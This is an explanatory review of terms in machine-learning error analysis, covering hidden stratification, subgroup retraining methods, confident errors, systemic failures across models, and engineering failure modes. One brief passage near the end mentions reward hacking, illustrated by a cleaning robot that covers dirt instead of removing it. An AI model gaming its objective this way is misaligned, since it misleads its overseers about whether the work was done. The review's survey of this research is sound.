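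Clustering failed on the bone and joint X-rays. Images with implants made up 29% of the high-error cluster and 26% of the low-error one, and images with degenerative disease made up 12% and 8%, so the clusters did not separate either subclass from the rest. A large performance gap evidently does not guarantee that simple clustering will find the subclass responsible. The authors describe the method as a first attempt, only roughly tuned, and later methods improve on it.

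### Two senses of the term

The term has had two meanings since the preprint by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues, and the published version keeps both. In the body of the preprint, they define hidden stratification as the presence of "unrecognized subsets of cases" that may affect a model and its patients. This is a property of the data and their labels, and it exists before anyone trains a model. In the abstract, the term refers to a model's poor performance on subsets that nobody identified during training or testing.

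The second sense spread quickly. Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020), in *Addressing Hidden Stratification*, use the name for the problem that performance varies across unknown subclasses. Some later sources also drop the requirement that the subset be unknown. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* says hidden stratification occurs when a system is accurate on average but much worse on certain subsets. Under that description, it is hard to distinguish from an error slice.

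A model might find 95% of solid lung tumours and 95% of subsolid ones, even though its labels never separated the two. This is hidden stratification in the first sense, because the data contain unlabelled subclasses, but not in the second, because the model does equally well on both.

*Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification* tested a model for collapsed lungs in several clinically meaningful subgroups. Its AUC was 0.981 for simple cases and 0.997 for tension pneumothorax, a dangerous form in which pressure builds up in the chest. The researchers treated an AUC difference above 0.05 as clinically significant, and performance in every subgroup was statistically no worse than overall. They conclude that a comprehensively trained model can be "resilient to hidden stratification". If hidden stratification means the presence of unlabeled subclasses, the model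 has it and copes with it. If it means poor performance on those subclasses, the model has none in the groups they checked.

A model can also fail on a group that has a label. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* studied models that look for abnormalities in mammograms. The models were more likely to miss architectural distortion, a disturbance in the normal pattern of breast tissue, even after the researchers accounted for breast density, race and age. The researchers could check this because they had a label for the distortion. The group is an error slice, but it isn't hidden stratification in either of the original study's senses, because someone had already recognised it.

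| Case | Unrecognised subsets exist | Poor performance on an unrecognised subset | Poor performance on any subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlabelled subclasses, equal performance | Yes | No | No |
| Unlabelled subclass on which the model fails | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Labelled group on which the model fails, no other subsets | No | No | Yes |

"Labelled" is ambiguous, because a subclass label may exist but go unused in training or in the reported results. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues trained models on the superclasses of CIFAR-100 and withheld the subclass labels that come with the dataset. They also mention a skin-lesion dataset with more than 2,000 diagnostic subclasses, for which the published results covered only the top-level categories, so readers could not see how well each subclass was classified.

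No schema lists every meaningful difference between patients, so nearly every medical dataset has hidden stratification in the first sense, and finding it is unsurprising. Claiming hidden stratification in the second sense requires measuring a performance gap. The two senses also have different remedies. Labelling the subsolid tumours means they are no longer a hidden stratum in the data, but it doesn't change the model. Retraining the model may close the gap, even without new labels.

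*Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World* (Adhikarla, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a survey of distribution shift, lists hidden stratification as another name for subgroup distribution shift and shortly afterwards describes it as the cause of such shifts. This confuses a cause with its effect. Distribution shift occurs when the data a model is used on differ from its training data, but a model can fail on a hidden subclass without any shift. The CIFAR-100 subclasses were equally common throughout the dataset, and the performance gaps still appeared.

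An existing gap between subclasses does more harm when the data shift toward the subclass the model handles worse. If a model finds 95% of collapsed lungs with a chest drain and 60% of those without, its sensitivity is 88% where four in five of these patients have a drain. In an emergency department where only one in five has a drain, its sensitivity would be 67%.

The published abstract by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues reports relative performance differences of over 20%, but the pathology recommendations omit the word "relative" and cite the study for differences that "can exceed 20%". The fall in AUC from 0.94 to 0.77 is 0.17 in absolute terms, which is 18% of the higher value and 22% of the lower.

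### GEORGE: retraining for the worst cluster

In *No Subclass Left Behind*, Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2022) present GEORGE, a method meant to "measure and mitigate" hidden stratification without subclass labels. They use "hidden stratification" in the second sense, because they aim to reduce a performance gap.

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all examples, so a rare subclass has little influence. If the subclass labels were available, one could instead minimise the loss of the worst subclass:

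minimise, over all possible models, the largest value of (average loss on subclass c), taken over every subclass c

For example, a model might have an average loss of 0.2 on 900 images of one kind and 1.0 on 100 images of another, which gives an overall loss of 0.28. A change that moves these losses to 0.15 and 1.2 lowers the overall loss to 0.255, so it is an improvement under the ordinary training objective. It is worse under the worst-group objective, because the highest group loss rises from 1.0 to 1.2.

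GEORGE replaces the missing subclass labels with clusters. It first trains an ordinary classifier on the superclass labels, then takes each training image's representation from the layer just before the output. It reduces these representations to fewer dimensions and clusters them separately within each superclass. If the task is to tell birds from frogs, the bird images are clustered only with each other, perhaps into birds in flight and birds in the nest. GEORGE chooses the number of clusters using a standard score of how compact and well separated they are. Ordinary clustering often missed small groups, which are the ones the classifier is most likely to fail on, so GEORGE also tries splitting the data more finely and discards splits that look spurious.

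In the last step, GEORGE trains a new classifier using group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which minimises the average loss on whichever cluster is currently worst. Training produces many versions of the classifier, and GEORGE keeps the one with the best result on its worst cluster in a separate validation set.

The method relies on the fact that a classifier's answer depends only on the representation. If two subclasses have exactly the same distribution there, the classifier must be equally accurate on both. If one has a higher error, a larger share of its images must lie on the wrong side of the boundary between the classes, so the two subclasses must be at least partly separable. The larger the difference in error, the more separable they are. A clustering algorithm may still fail to separate them, as happened with the bone and joint X-rays.

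Sohoni and colleagues tested GEORGE on four image tasks where they knew some subclasses but withheld the labels. In one, Waterbirds, a model has to tell land birds from water birds, and 95% of the birds appear against the matching background. Accuracy on the worst subclass rose from 63.3% with ordinary training to 76.2% with GEORGE, while overall accuracy fell from 97.3% to 95.7%. Their headline gain of up to 22 points comes from a variant of this experiment, in which they gave rare subclasses more weight when choosing the final version of each model.

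On CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, the task was to recognise blond hair, and ordinary training did badly on blond men, who make up 6% of the blond faces. GEORGE raised accuracy on the worst subclass from 40.3% to 53.7%, but group DRO with the true subclass labels reached 89.3%. GEORGE did worse because its clusters did not isolate blond men. The cluster that best matched them contained 88% of them, but they made up only 14% of its members. When the researchers clustered images by the representation of a large network trained on other photographs, accuracy on the worst subclass rose to 87.3%, but that representation did worse than the original on the other three datasets.

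On skin lesion images, retraining barely helped. The AUC for benign lesions that had needed a biopsy was 0.875 with ordinary training, 0.876 with GEORGE and 0.875 even with the true subclass labels. Sohoni and colleagues distinguish subclasses on which models do poorly because they are rare from those that are inherently hard because they resemble another superclass. The biopsied lesions seem to be inherently hard, since doctors also found them difficult to judge by eye.

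The clusters were still informative. Almost half the benign images contained a brightly coloured patch, which made them easy to classify and helped the overall AUC reach 0.957. In 70% of the runs, GEORGE also found a cluster in which most lesions had needed a biopsy, a distinction missing from the training labels. A clinic that set one threshold from the overall results would get lower sensitivity than expected on the difficult cases.

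Developers can also use clusters to estimate a model's accuracy on its worst subclass, but the estimate may be too high. On CelebA, the ordinary model had 95.7% accuracy overall, 56.7% on the worst cluster and 40.3% on the worst true subclass, so a developer looking at the clusters would have seen the problem but underestimated it.

Both GEORGE and the original study use "subclass" broadly, for any group defined by an attribute that the class label omits. Water birds on land form a subclass even though they are not a biological kind of water bird, and collapsed lungs treated with a drain form one even though the disease is the same. This broad usage is a large part of why hidden stratification overlaps so much with the error slices of computer vision.

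### Medical work in 2025 and 2026

Recent medical papers still use both senses. In *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025), Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues write that hidden stratifications exist because metadata are limited, and that they can lead to unnoticed performance gaps. Metadata are the recorded facts about an image other than its diagnosis, such as the patient's age or the type of scanner. In this usage, the stratification is in the data, and a performance gap is one possible effect of it.

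Researchers found a group of 738 skin-lesion images on which a classifier was only 5% accurate. All but 17 of the lesions were benign, so the classifier must have called nearly every benign lesion in the group malignant. The groups their algorithm found matched lesion colour and size well but patients' sex poorly. Dividing the images directly by colour or by size had not revealed performance gaps this large.

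Bissoto and colleagues' 2026 study of enlarged hearts still uses "hidden stratifications" in the data sense, to mean unrecognised subsets. It also provides a small test of GEORGE's second step on real medical data. The researchers noticed many pacemakers in one of the two groups with the lowest accuracy. They used membership of that group as a substitute for a pacemaker label and retrained the model with group DRO. Balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) on pacemaker cases rose from 70.0% to 73.2%. The improvement is modest, and it is uncertain because only 200 test images had pacemaker annotations.

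*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) instead uses hidden stratification in the performance sense, to mean that performance degrades because of properties of the image signal that no clinical record contains. The missing information is about how a machine produced the image rather than about subtypes of disease. The paper also objects to clustering by the model's own representation, on the grounds that training pushes networks to ignore variation irrelevant to the task.

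The argument behind GEORGE partly answers this objection. If a property of the image changes the model's accuracy, the representation must retain some trace of that property. But the trace could be faint, and a clustering algorithm might group the images by a more prominent property. The two positions are compatible if the objection is only that an algorithm may miss the group in practice, even when the group is separable in principle.

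Metadata are often missing outside research. A review cited by Bissoto and colleagues found that fewer than 4% of the medical AI devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration came with information on race or ethnicity, and fewer than 19% with results by age group. *Beyond Metadata* presents CAPRA, a method for this situation. CAPRA assumes a large training set with diagnoses but no metadata, and a small set of images with recorded attributes such as age group, sex and image quality. Once in use, it has only the images.

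For each attribute, CAPRA uses a separate model that estimates the value from the image. It corrects these estimates on the small set, so that when a model gives a 70% chance of poor image quality, the quality should be poor in about 70% of such cases. It then weights each attribute by how reliable its estimates are and how much the diagnostic model's performance varies across its values:

weight of an attribute = (trust × disparity) ÷ (sum of trust × disparity over all attributes)

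If image quality had a trust of 0.9 and a disparity of 10 points, and age had a trust of 0.6 and a disparity of 20 points, the products would be 9 and 12, so age would get 57% of the weight even though its estimates are less reliable. CAPRA can use the weights to retrain the diagnostic model with more emphasis on groups where the model does badly, or it can pass the estimated groups to another training method.

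The researchers added CAPRA to five existing training methods on images of the retina, the skin and the chest. Accuracy on the worst group improved in 14 of the 15 combinations, and balanced accuracy in 11. On retinal images, the best method's accuracy on the worst group rose from 66.9% to 79.0%. The exception was a method that already did well on chest X-rays, where accuracy on the worst group fell from 77.7% to 74.5% and balanced accuracy from 89.5% to 81.0%. CAPRA may help little when a training method already handles the main groups, and it can lower accuracy.

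The worst-group figures leave out groups below a minimum size, which makes the figures more stable but excludes the rarest patients. The attribute linked to the largest gap was age in the retina task and the position of the lesion in the skin task, so a hospital can't simply copy a list of groups from another specialty.

CAPRA addresses a narrower problem than the one Oakden-Rayner and colleagues described. The attributes and their possible values are known, and only the value for each image is missing. This is closer to an automated version of what they call schema completion than to a search for unknown subclasses. In the collapsed-lung example, CAPRA could have estimated which images showed a drain only if someone had already listed drains as an attribute.

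## Unknown unknowns and systemic failures: similar words with an added condition

Whether a model makes a systematic error depends only on which inputs it gets wrong. The term "unknown unknown" adds a condition about the model's confidence in its wrong answer, and "systemic failure", as used in research on the social effects of machine learning, adds one about how many models fail. Neither definition requires the failing inputs to have anything in common, so neither term is a stricter version of "systematic error".

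### Errors made with high confidence

Most classifiers attach a confidence score to each answer, such as "cat, 97%". *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) calls a wrong answer with low confidence a known unknown and a wrong answer with high confidence an unknown unknown. The terms come from a remark by Donald Rumsfeld, a former US defence secretary. Developers can find known unknowns by having people check the answers with the lowest scores. Unknown unknowns are harder to find because nothing in the model's output marks them as doubtful.

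Suppose a developer trains a classifier on black dogs and on white and brown cats. Colour separates the two classes perfectly in these images, so the classifier may learn to rely on colour alone. If it does, it will label white dogs "cat" with high confidence. Each white dog is an unknown unknown, and the white dogs together are a blindspot, as Plumb and colleagues use the term.

The two terms often don't apply to the same errors, though. Suppose a classifier gives a confidence of 99% to each of 10,000 photographs and is right on 9,900 of them. Its confidence matches its accuracy, but it still makes 100 confident errors. If these have nothing in common, they are unknown unknowns but not a systematic error. Now suppose another classifier is right on 95% of ordinary photographs but only 55% of those taken through a wet lens, and its confidence on the wet-lens photographs is always close to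 55%. The 40-point gap makes this a clear systematic error, but the group contains no unknown unknowns.

The terms also differ in that an unknown unknown is a single input, whereas a systematic error concerns a group of inputs, usually including some that the model gets right. Some researchers working on language models use "unknown unknown" for the individual error and "blind spot" for a region where such errors cluster.

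Researchers have no agreed threshold for "high" confidence. Lakkaraju and colleagues used 0.65 in their experiments. With two classes, the chosen answer normally has a confidence of at least 0.5, so 0.65 is fairly low.

### Paying people to find confident errors

Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost (2011), in *Beat the Machine*, studied classifiers that check web pages for hate speech or adult content so that advertisers can avoid appearing next to it. Checking random pages is a slow way to find what such a classifier misses. If one page in 1,000 contains hate speech and the classifier is 95% accurate on each class, a reviewer has to look at about 20,000 pages to find one hateful page that the classifier missed. The same pages would include about 1,000 false alarms.

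They instead paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to look for pages the classifier would get wrong. In the first version, workers earned one cent for every five web addresses and up to 50 cents for each one the classifier got wrong. People the researchers trusted decided what each page contained. Workers had to wait between a few minutes and a few hours to learn whether they had succeeded, which made it hard for them to improve.

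In the second version, workers saw the classifier's answer immediately. But they mostly submitted harmless pages it had flagged, because these were much easier to find than hateful pages it had missed. Some workers also cheated by submitting random addresses and insisting the classifier was wrong. The researchers then split the work into two tasks, one for each kind of error, so that the system could reject irrelevant submissions immediately.

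Finally, they tied the reward to the classifier's confidence. A worker who found an error made with nearly 100% confidence got the full 50 cents. An error made with 75% confidence earned less, and even a correct classification earned a small bonus if the classifier had been unsure. With this scale, they didn't need a threshold between known unknowns and unknown unknowns.

The workers' results were compared with those of a standard check, in which reviewers inspect equal numbers of pages from each range of confidence scores. For adult content, the classifier had mislabeled more than 25% of the pages that workers submitted, compared with 16% of the pages in the standard check. For hate speech, the figures were 27% and 9%. About a quarter of the errors that workers found were pages the classifier had labeled harmless with 100% confidence. Most errors from the standard check were pages it had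 classified with low confidence.

Sampling only low-confidence pages would have raised the error rate in the standard check, but it would have found only known unknowns. The difference in the kind of error found is therefore more informative than the percentages. The percentages also aren't error rates for the classifiers, because the workers were deliberately looking for failures.

The researchers also tested whether the errors the workers found were isolated. They trained a new model on some of these errors to tell the hateful or adult pages the classifier had missed from the harmless pages it had flagged. The new model did well on others it had not been trained on, so the errors must have had some pattern. It did badly on errors from the standard check, and a model trained on those did badly on the errors the workers found.

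This supports the claim that many of the confident errors were systematic, but it doesn't show that the classifier performs worse on any describable group of pages. The classifier may be right on most pages similar to the ones it got wrong, as in Plumb and colleagues' zebra example.

In an interview with the NYU Center for Data Science, Ipeirotis said that people are useful because they can think of cases that the data lack, whereas a model and the usual measures of its performance are limited to the "closed world" of the data at hand. Google later applied the idea to photographs. Google Research's *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning* announced a public competition to find images that models misclassify with confidence.

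### Searching a fixed collection

Lakkaraju and colleagues wanted an algorithm to choose which inputs to check, so that people would only have to supply the correct labels. The algorithm needs no access to the model's inner workings or training data. It starts with unlabelled inputs and the model's answers and confidence scores for them. The user picks a critical class, for which false positives are harmful, and the algorithm considers only inputs that the model assigned to that class with confidence above the threshold. In the cats and dogs example, it would consider only confident answers of "cat".

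The algorithm first divides these inputs into groups. A standard data-mining method proposes short rules for membership, such as the presence of certain words in a review or certain patches in an image. The algorithm then repeatedly adds the rule that covers the most remaining inputs relative to a penalty for poor grouping, until every input belongs to a group. The penalty is lower when a group's members have similar features and confidence scores and differ from the members of other groups. The algorithm groups inputs this way because a model that is wrong about one input may well be wrong about similar inputs that it gave similar scores.

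The algorithm then has to decide which group to sample from. This is a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who must choose among slot machines without knowing which pays best. It proceeds as follows:

1. Draw one input from each group and ask a person for its correct label.
2. Score each result. A confident error earns 1 point, and every label costs up to 0.2 points, depending on the effort it takes.
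3. Estimate the average score in each group and add a bonus for uncertainty, which is larger for groups with few samples.
4. Draw the next input from the group with the highest total, and repeat until the labelling budget runs out.

As the search finds a group's errors, fewer remain, so the algorithm gives less weight to old results from groups it has since sampled heavily. If a group had 40 images left when a result came in and has 20 left now, that result counts half as much. Results from a group it hasn't sampled since keep their full weight.

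Lakkaraju and colleagues tested the method on film-review sentences, sentences labelled as subjective or objective, Amazon reviews, and photographs of cats and dogs. They set the budget at 20% of the confident answers in the critical class. On all four datasets, the grouping concentrated the errors. Entropy, a measure of how evenly the errors were spread across groups, was 32–37% lower than after shuffling the inputs among groups of the same sizes.

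They evaluated the search by its regret, the difference between an ideal search's score and the algorithm's. The algorithm had the lowest regret of the bandit methods on three datasets, but an existing method did slightly better on the Amazon reviews. The full procedure also beat random sampling, a search for unusual inputs, and a check of the least confident answers. In the photographs, the search focused more on brown dogs, which were missing from the training data, than on white cats, which were included.

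In three of the four datasets, however, the researchers had created the errors by removing certain kinds of examples from the training data. The results show that the algorithm can exploit clusters of confident errors when they exist, but are weak evidence that confident errors usually cluster. The Amazon test was closer to ordinary use, because the model had learned from electronics reviews and had to classify book reviews.

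Lakkaraju and colleagues consider only unknown unknowns that arise from biases in the training data. They explicitly assume that these errors are concentrated in certain parts of the data and that the available features can distinguish those parts. If either assumption fails, the algorithm can do no better than a blind search. Their definition of unknown unknowns covers every confident error, but their method is designed for those that are also systematic, which is probably one reason later researchers came to treat the terms as synonyms.

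### What ESCAPE loses by merging the terms

In their paper on ESCAPE, a visual tool for investigating classifier errors, Ahn and colleagues define systematic errors, blind spots and unknown unknowns in the same way, as a model's failure on a group of inputs with similar meaning. This definition does not depend on the model's confidence. In one of their examples, the classifier mistakes a white dog for a cat, and all three terms do apply to that case.

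The merged definition leaves out isolated confident errors, which may still be serious. It also doesn't separate failing groups on which the model is confident from those on which it is unsure, and that difference matters for deciding what to do about them. Suppose a hospital sends every X-ray on which a model's confidence is below 80% to a radiologist, and the model is wrong on 45 of 100 X-rays in some group. If its confidence on those X-rays is about 55%, the radiologist sees all 45 errors and can correct them, but if it is about 95%, the radiologist sees none. The performance gap is the same, but in the first case the hospital already has a partial safeguard.

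In the first step of ESCAPE's workflow, users inspect both the misclassifications and the model's confidence, and the display highlights unknown unknowns separately. Users can therefore tell groups where the model is confidently wrong from groups where it is wrong but uncertain, although ESCAPE's definition leaves out this distinction and the paper has no separate terms for the two.

### Failed by every model

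Plumb and colleagues use "systemic error" to mean systematic error. Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023) use "systemic failure" differently in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*. A person experiences systemic failure if every model or decision-maker in some area is wrong about them. The "ecosystem" is the set of models that a person might encounter, such as the hiring systems of all the firms they apply to.

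In their example, three companies consider ten great candidates. If each company wrongly rejects the same two, those two get no offers. If each company rejects a different pair, every candidate gets at least one offer. Each company's error rate is 20% in both cases, so analyzing each company's system separately wouldn't reveal the difference.

By chance alone, all the models will fail some of the same people, and more of them if the models are inaccurate. Toups and colleagues therefore compare the observed rate of these shared failures with the rate they would expect if the models' errors were independent. If three models each have an error rate of 10%, all three would be expected to fail 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%, of people and to be right on 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 72.9%. Outcomes are "homogeneous" if it is more common than expected for all the models to fail and for all of them to be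 right, and less common for their results to be mixed.

The data came from an audit of systems sold by companies including Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft. It covers three systems for each of three tasks: recognising emotions in faces, recognising spoken commands, and judging whether a text is positive or negative. According to Stanford HAI's *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* (2023), the 11 datasets contain 1.7 million data points from 2020 to 2022. The table shows four of the datasets, and its expected rates are the three systems' error rates multiplied together.

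| Dataset and task | Error rates of the three systems | Expected rate of failure by all three | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIGIT, spoken commands | 21.7%, 25.9%, 47.2% | 2.7% | 12.9% |
| FLUENT, spoken commands | 1.9%, 2.5%, 8.1% | 0.004% | about 1% |
| FER+, facial emotions | 15.6%, 31.6%, 32.3% | 1.6% | 6.6% |
| WAIMAI, sentiment | 11.0%, 15.1%, 18.1% | 0.3% | 6.5% |

The observed rate of systemic failure was higher than the expected rate in all 11 datasets. It was often about half the error rate of the most accurate system. In those cases, when that system failed a user, there was only about an even chance that at least one of the other two would work.

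Systems can fail on the same inputs without sharing a flaw, because some inputs may be harder for all of them. Suppose three systems each have an overall error rate of 10%, made up of 35% on a difficult quarter of the inputs and about 1.7% on the rest. Even if their errors are independent within each part, all three fail on about 1.1% of inputs, roughly 11 times the 0.1% expected if their errors were independent across all inputs. Toups and colleagues found that a statistical model of this kind could fit their data, but only if about a quarter of the inputs were around 3.5 times as error-prone as average.

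Toups and colleagues deliberately don't correct the baseline for difficulty, because what is hard for one kind of model may be easy for another or for a person. In the FER+ data, systemic failures were more common for faces on which human annotators disagreed, but they also occurred for faces on which nearly everyone agreed. Difficulty therefore seems to be part of the explanation. Another part may be that companies use similar training data or components, but Toups and colleagues couldn't check this because little is known about how the commercial systems were built.

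Better models did little to reduce systemic failures. Amazon's system improved on the WAIMAI texts between 2020 and 2021, but texts that the other two systems also got wrong made up 36.7% of its original errors and only 11.6% of its corrections. It fixed 78 systemic failures and created 78 new ones.

Toups and colleagues also examined the answers of two models and two dermatologists on 656 images of skin lesions. For the darkest skin tones, the models failed together 8.2 percentage points more often than expected. For the lightest, they did so 1.5 points less often than expected. The dermatologists' shared errors were more common overall but did not vary significantly with skin tone.

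How these failures affect people's lives is uncertain. Each data point is one recording, face or text, and if all three systems got a person's recording wrong, that person's next recording might still be recognized correctly. Toups told Stanford HAI that the team doesn't know where the systems are in use or who is affected.

Systemic failure and systematic error can also occur separately. Suppose three models each misclassify 20% of night photographs and 5% of daytime ones, but never fail on the same photograph. Each model has a systematic error on night photographs, but there are no systemic failures. If all three models instead failed on a few photographs that had nothing else in common, there would be systemic failures without a systematic error.

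### Systemic bias in institutions

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses "systemic" in a third way. In its report *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues (2022) divide bias into systemic, statistical and human types. They link systemic bias to institutions and society, and argue that developers who look only at datasets and algorithms will miss it.

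A model can reproduce this kind of bias without any measured performance gap. Suppose a company has long passed over qualified women for promotion and trains a model to predict its past decisions. The labels record whom the company promoted rather than who deserved it, so the model might be 90% accurate for both men and women, and a search for error slices would miss the bias.

"Systematic" also appears in the same report's description of statistical bias, which distorts a result consistently, whereas random errors tend to cancel out. This meaning also differs slightly from the one used in research on slices. A model that overestimates everyone's income by 5% is systematically inaccurate, but it doesn't necessarily do worse on any particular group.

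### Which sense to assume

In research on crowdsourcing and image classification, "unknown unknown" usually means a confident error. *Do Not Trust a Model Because It is Confident* (2022) uses it in this sense for models that predict whether students will succeed in a course. But descriptions of a single project can differ on whether the error must be confident. Google announced its competition as a search for confident errors, while *Adversarial Test Set for Image Classification*, which reports on the competition, describes participants as looking for images that models classify incorrectly. If a paper has neither a confidence threshold nor a reward based on confidence, the term may just mean a systematic error or an unexpected mistake.

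Outside these fields, "unknown unknowns" can mean something other than a model's errors. In computer security, *Wild Patterns* (2017) uses the phrase for attacks that designers cannot predict. In database research, it can mean records missing from the available sources, as in Chung's *Estimating the Impact of Unknown Unknowns on Aggregate Query Results* (2015).

The noun after "systemic" helps show which meaning is intended. In a paper on blindspots, "systemic error" most likely means that one model fails on a group of inputs. In work on hiring, lending or algorithmic monoculture (the reliance of many organisations on the same models), "systemic failure" more likely means that several models fail the same person. "Systemic bias" in a policy document usually concerns institutions. The 2026 papers on slices by Liu and colleagues and Konforti and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by using "systematic".

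## Failure mode: a group of inputs, a cause or a behaviour

Engineers used the term "failure mode" before machine learning researchers did, and with a narrower meaning. In machine learning it can mean a group of inputs, as "error slice" does, but also the cause of the errors or what a system does when it fails. Counts of failure modes from two papers may therefore be counts of different things.

### The engineering sense

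Electropedia, the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), defines a failure mode as the "manner in which failure occurs". A valve may fail by not opening, an engine by not starting, and software by timing out too early. Engineers can identify the mode from the lost function, so they can record it before anyone knows the cause.

Causes and effects have their own names. The glossary of PTC, a software company, gives defective soldering as an example of a failure cause. A failure mechanism is the process that leads from the cause to the failure, and a failure effect is the consequence for the product. IEC's *Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA and FMECA)* (2018) describes a systematic way for engineers to identify modes of failure and their effects on the part and on the larger system. Identifying the causes is optional.

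For a pedestrian detector in a car, the failure mode might be "does not report a pedestrian who is there". The cause might be a lack of night scenes in the training data, and the effect might be that the car doesn't brake. "Pedestrians at night" is a condition under which the failure is more common, not the failure mode, cause or effect. However, researchers who look for error slices often call this kind of condition a failure mode.

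Engineers do not always distinguish the terms either. According to IEEE's *Failure Mode*, they typically classify failure modes by physical mechanism, by observable symptom or by effect on the next level of the system. PTC's definition of a failure mode covers a type of defect, a consequence and how people observe the failure. Electropedia's *failure modes and effects analysis* entry (2015) is stricter and advises against the phrase "fault mode", because a fault is a state and a failure mode is a change of state.

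### Systematic and random failures in safety engineering

Safety engineers use the word "systematic" in a slightly different sense from machine learning researchers. Electropedia's *systematic failure* entry (2014) defines the term as a failure with a deterministic link to a cause that only a change to the design, manufacturing process, operating procedures or something similar can remove. *Systematic and random error in systems* (Morgan, 2018) quotes a definition of a random hardware failure as one that occurs at a random time and results from degradation of the hardware.

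Engineers cannot predict a random failure with certainty, but they may know the rate. If each of 1,000 valves has a 1% chance of seizing within a year, about ten will seize, though nobody can tell which. IADC Lexicon's *Random Failure* contrasts this with systematic failures, which happen with probability 1 once certain conditions are met. Its example is a software bug, which causes a failure whenever the input activates it. It also warns against confusing "systematic" with "systemic", which here means "at system level".

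The boundary isn't always clear. On a system safety mailing list, Morgan called the definitions "more than a little mystifying" and thought the one for random failures was incomplete, giving the example of a few stray photons that change a bit in a computer's memory.

Most trained classifiers give the same answer each time they receive the same image. If one mistakes a particular blurred bicycle for a dog, it will repeat the mistake on that image until someone changes the model. This failure is systematic in the engineering sense, but researchers who study slices would call it a one-off error if the image has nothing in common with the model's other errors. A classifier that is right on 60% of night photographs has a systematic error in these researchers' sense, but darkness alone does not always make it fail. A safety engineer would want to know what separates the 40% it gets wrong from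 the rest.

### A group, a problem type or a cause

Konforti and colleagues mostly use "failure mode" for what the members of an error slice have in common, such as skin cancer on darker skin. Their method, CB-SLICE, applies to concept bottleneck models, which first predict concepts that people can understand, such as "dark skin" or "asymmetry", and then choose a class using only those predictions.

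The method starts with images that the model misclassified and picks out the concepts that most affect the final answers. It then clusters the images by the model's predictions for those concepts. To describe a cluster, it changes one concept at a time and measures how much each change affects whether an image belongs to that cluster.

Konforti and colleagues test CB-SLICE on datasets with known error slices, such as land birds photographed over water, and check how well the discovered slices match them. They therefore treat a failure mode as a group of inputs when scoring, but their explanations of the errors are more specific than the groups. The model classified about 80% of the land birds on water correctly, so the background alone did not determine the errors. In one slice, the model wrongly predicted that land birds were "medium size", a concept that occurs with water birds in about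 94% of cases.

In another experiment, the model had to add pairs of handwritten digits. CB-SLICE found a slice in which the model read a 3 on the right as a 2 and gave the sum as 5 instead of 6. This describes how the model fails, which is close to the engineering sense of "failure mode".

Gannamaneni and colleagues use "failure mode" as an umbrella term for problems such as hidden stratification and fairness-related bias. They write that the existence of these modes implies that the model does worse than average on some slices. A single failure mode in this sense could include dozens of slices. Liu and colleagues use the term for three ways in which training data can produce error slices. An engineer would call these causes. *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (2022) calls the technical reasons behind real-world harms "failure causes" and classifies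 them separately from the system's purpose and the methods used to build it.

### Feature patterns that go with errors

*Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction* (Singla, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) describes failure modes as patterns of visual features associated with a high error rate. Its method, Barlow, is inspired by fault tree analysis, in which safety engineers trace a failure back to the combinations of events that could produce it.

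Barlow works on one class at a time. It takes all images whose correct label is that class to study false negatives, and all images the model assigned to that class to study false positives. A second network, trained to withstand small deliberate changes to its input, converts each image into a list of features. People find such networks' features easier to interpret. Barlow keeps the 20 features that carry the most information about whether the model is wrong, then fits a decision tree, a sequence of questions about feature values, with at most three questions in a row.

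Each path through the tree defines a group of images. Barlow reports the group as a failure mode if its error rate exceeds the average by a set margin and it contains at least a set share of all the errors. The user can adjust both thresholds, so the number of failure modes depends partly on them.

In one example, an ordinary image classifier got 30.9% of purses wrong. One feature appeared to respond to buckles. The branch of the tree where this feature was weak had an error rate of 41.8% and contained 64% of the errors on purses. These figures imply that the branch held about 47% of the purses and that the error rate on the others was about 21%.

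The model still recognised most purses without a visible buckle, so a missing buckle made an error more likely but not certain. Singla and colleagues write that Barlow shows how input characteristics correlate with failures. A person has to decide whether the model relies on something irrelevant to the class, such as food on a plate, or gives too much weight to something relevant, such as a buckle on a purse.

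### Failures of a whole system

*Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019), a taxonomy from Microsoft and Harvard, divides failures into intentional and unintentional ones. In an intentional failure, an attacker makes the system misclassify something, infers private training data or steals the algorithm. In an unintentional failure, the system produces a result that is formally correct but completely unsafe.

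*Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) refers readers to this taxonomy for 11 categories of attack. Its own examples of unintentional failures include reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score in a way its designers did not want. For example, a cleaning robot might cover up dirt instead of removing it.

These failures can occur without a group of inputs on which accuracy is low. A search for error slices would miss the theft of a model that always gives the right answer, and it would miss the cleaning robot's failure because the robot does well on the measure its designers chose.

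### Why failure modes are hard to count

Even if everyone agreed that a failure mode is a group of inputs, they could divide the same errors into different failure modes. Suppose a test set has 400 photographs, 100 for each combination of day or night and dry or rainy weather. A model is wrong on every photograph taken at night or in the rain, which makes 300 errors. One analyst reports two failure modes, night (200 photographs) and rain in the daytime (100). Another reports rain (200) and dry weather at night (100).

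Both lists cover all 300 errors, include no correct answers and place each error in exactly one group. Further tests of the model couldn't show which list is right, because the lists describe the same behaviour.

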